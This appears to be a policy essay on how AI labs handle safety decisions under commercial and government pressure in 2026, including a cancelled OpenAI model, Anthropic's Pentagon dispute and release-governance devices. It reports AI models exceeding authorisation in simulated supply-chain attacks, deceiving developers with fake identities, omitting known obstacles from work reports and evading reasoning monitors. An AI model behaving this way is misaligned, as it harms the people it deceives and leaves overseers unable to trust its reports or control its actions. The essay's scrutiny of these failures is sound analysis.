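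Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that higher security standards in OpenAI's research systems required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In August, engineers still had a significant number of tasks to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which reduces the risk that a pause also stops the work meant to make the next model safer.

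OpenAI seems unlikely to have cancelled a "dangerous" model just to make its products sound powerful. Jackson accepts that talk of danger has helped AI companies in the past, but points to signs that investors now react badly to safety concerns. The cancellation also left a gap in the product line just before a sales event. The timing is a more plausible reason for doubt. OpenAI made the decision while it was dealing with a second breach of its research systems and intense public attention, so the case is better evidence of how the company behaves under scrutiny than of what it would do in a quiet month.

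The restraint was also selective. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, although the day the cancellation was reported, AISI published its finding that this model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, since GPT-6 Astra did well in the company's own tests of restraint. But withdrawing a product from paying customers costs more than not launching one, so a company under pressure is likely to demand stronger evidence before withdrawing it.

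The replacement makes the decision harder to judge. OpenAI told Bloomberg that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in telling users what work it had done. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That closely resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's second fault. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

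These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 could still be a big improvement on the cancelled model. Without the cancelled model's scores and a pass mark that applies to both, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI waited until it had fixed the problem or until it couldn't delay any longer.

On hacking, however, OpenAI restricted its new model despite having little commercial reason to do so. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cut the price for developers by 20%, but it responded to the model's greater skill with stricter default limits, which it acknowledges make the model less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

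Jackson mainly objects that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He gives the company credit for it, but argues that rivals have every incentive to use the delay to get ahead, and that governments should be able to assess a model and decide whether it is safe enough to release. He also doubts OpenAI's candour, because the company seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. One good decision is weak evidence that the next will be good when the same people can decide differently and nobody outside the company can stop them.

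### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Labs face pressure from customers as well as competitors. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, a customer of Anthropic, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On February 27, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can keep military contractors from using those products too. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

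The decision concerned physical power as well as software, since an autonomous weapon is a machine that an AI system controls. Machinery law doesn't cover weapons, so the limit came entirely from the terms on which Anthropic was willing to sell.

Anthropic held to those terms in the same week it dropped its promise to pause. The two decisions are compatible, and they suggest a narrow rule is easier to keep than a broad one. Anyone could tell whether the company had given up its ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the pause depended on whether safeguards were "adequate", a standard the company could reinterpret or rewrite under pressure.

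OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's order. OpenAI said that it had limits too, including one against using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's refusal may have made such terms easier to obtain, in which case its restraint achieved something even though a rival stepped in. But the terms are weaker than a ban set by the company itself, because the department can change its policy.

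Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. She said that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. Her main complaint was that the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her resignation shows that the person responsible for the company's robots believed it had rushed a decision about AI-controlled force, and that she saw leaving as her strongest available objection, though it doesn't prove that the terms were bad.

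Refusing the Pentagon hurt Anthropic, but only to a limited extent. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* refers to a new agreement between Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for US government agencies, "despite Pentagon blacklist". A company with many customers can survive refusing one, but a robotics start-up that depends on a single military contract would find this much harder.

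### Devices meant to resist pressure

A developer can prepare for these pressures by writing its criteria before it knows a model's results, giving a reviewer the power to block a release, publishing its reasons when leaders overrule that reviewer, and protecting employees who object. The three labs have adopted parts of this approach.

| Device | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
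| Criteria written first | Thresholds for hacking, with unpublished pass marks; no standard for Critical safeguards before Astra | A threshold for hacking; may choose the safeguards once a model reaches it | Public safety goals with dates, which are not binding; no formal threshold for hacking |
| A reviewer who can block | The advisory group can't; the board can reverse a decision | A governance function must approve external release at the critical level | A trust can request outside review of risk reports |
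| Published reasons | Reasons for major releases; no duty to disclose that leaders overruled the advisory group | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risk | Risk reports, with redactions |
| Protection for staff | A policy for raising concerns, and a duty to investigate | California law, for staff it covers | A reporting channel in the 2025 policy, plus California law |

A company that decides in January that a hacking agent must stay within its limits in 9,999 of 10,000 test runs would find it awkward to accept 9,950 in June. Anthropic's roadmap shows how a dated goal can work. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on October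 6. The page keeps the original wording, so readers can compare the promise with the result. A similar goal for hacking agents would be valuable.

But the company that writes a criterion can also change it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Listing them openly is good practice, and early thresholds will often need correction. A stronger safeguard would be to apply changes only to models whose test results nobody has seen yet.

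The power to block a release matters most when the evidence is mixed, because a company can then put its launch date ahead of an adviser's concerns. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release, but says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, a change in April 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This stops management from picking a friendly reviewer, but it doesn't give the Trust a veto over a release.

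OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires the company to admit when it lowers its safeguards because of a rival, is the best template for publishing reasons. The company could easily extend the rule to cases where leaders release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, by announcing each one with a short explanation. The announcement need not reveal technical secrets. Leaders could still overrule the group, but they would have to be willing to defend the decision in public.

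Of these measures, only protection for staff has firm legal backing. California's frontier AI law forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An OpenAI engineer who believed that a hacking agent could escape and cause catastrophic damage would have a good claim to protection.

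The law usually wouldn't protect a robot-safety engineer, because a robot that can fracture one person's skull falls far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. The engineer has to rely on ordinary employment and workplace-safety law, as Gruendel is doing, and may have to sue after losing the job.
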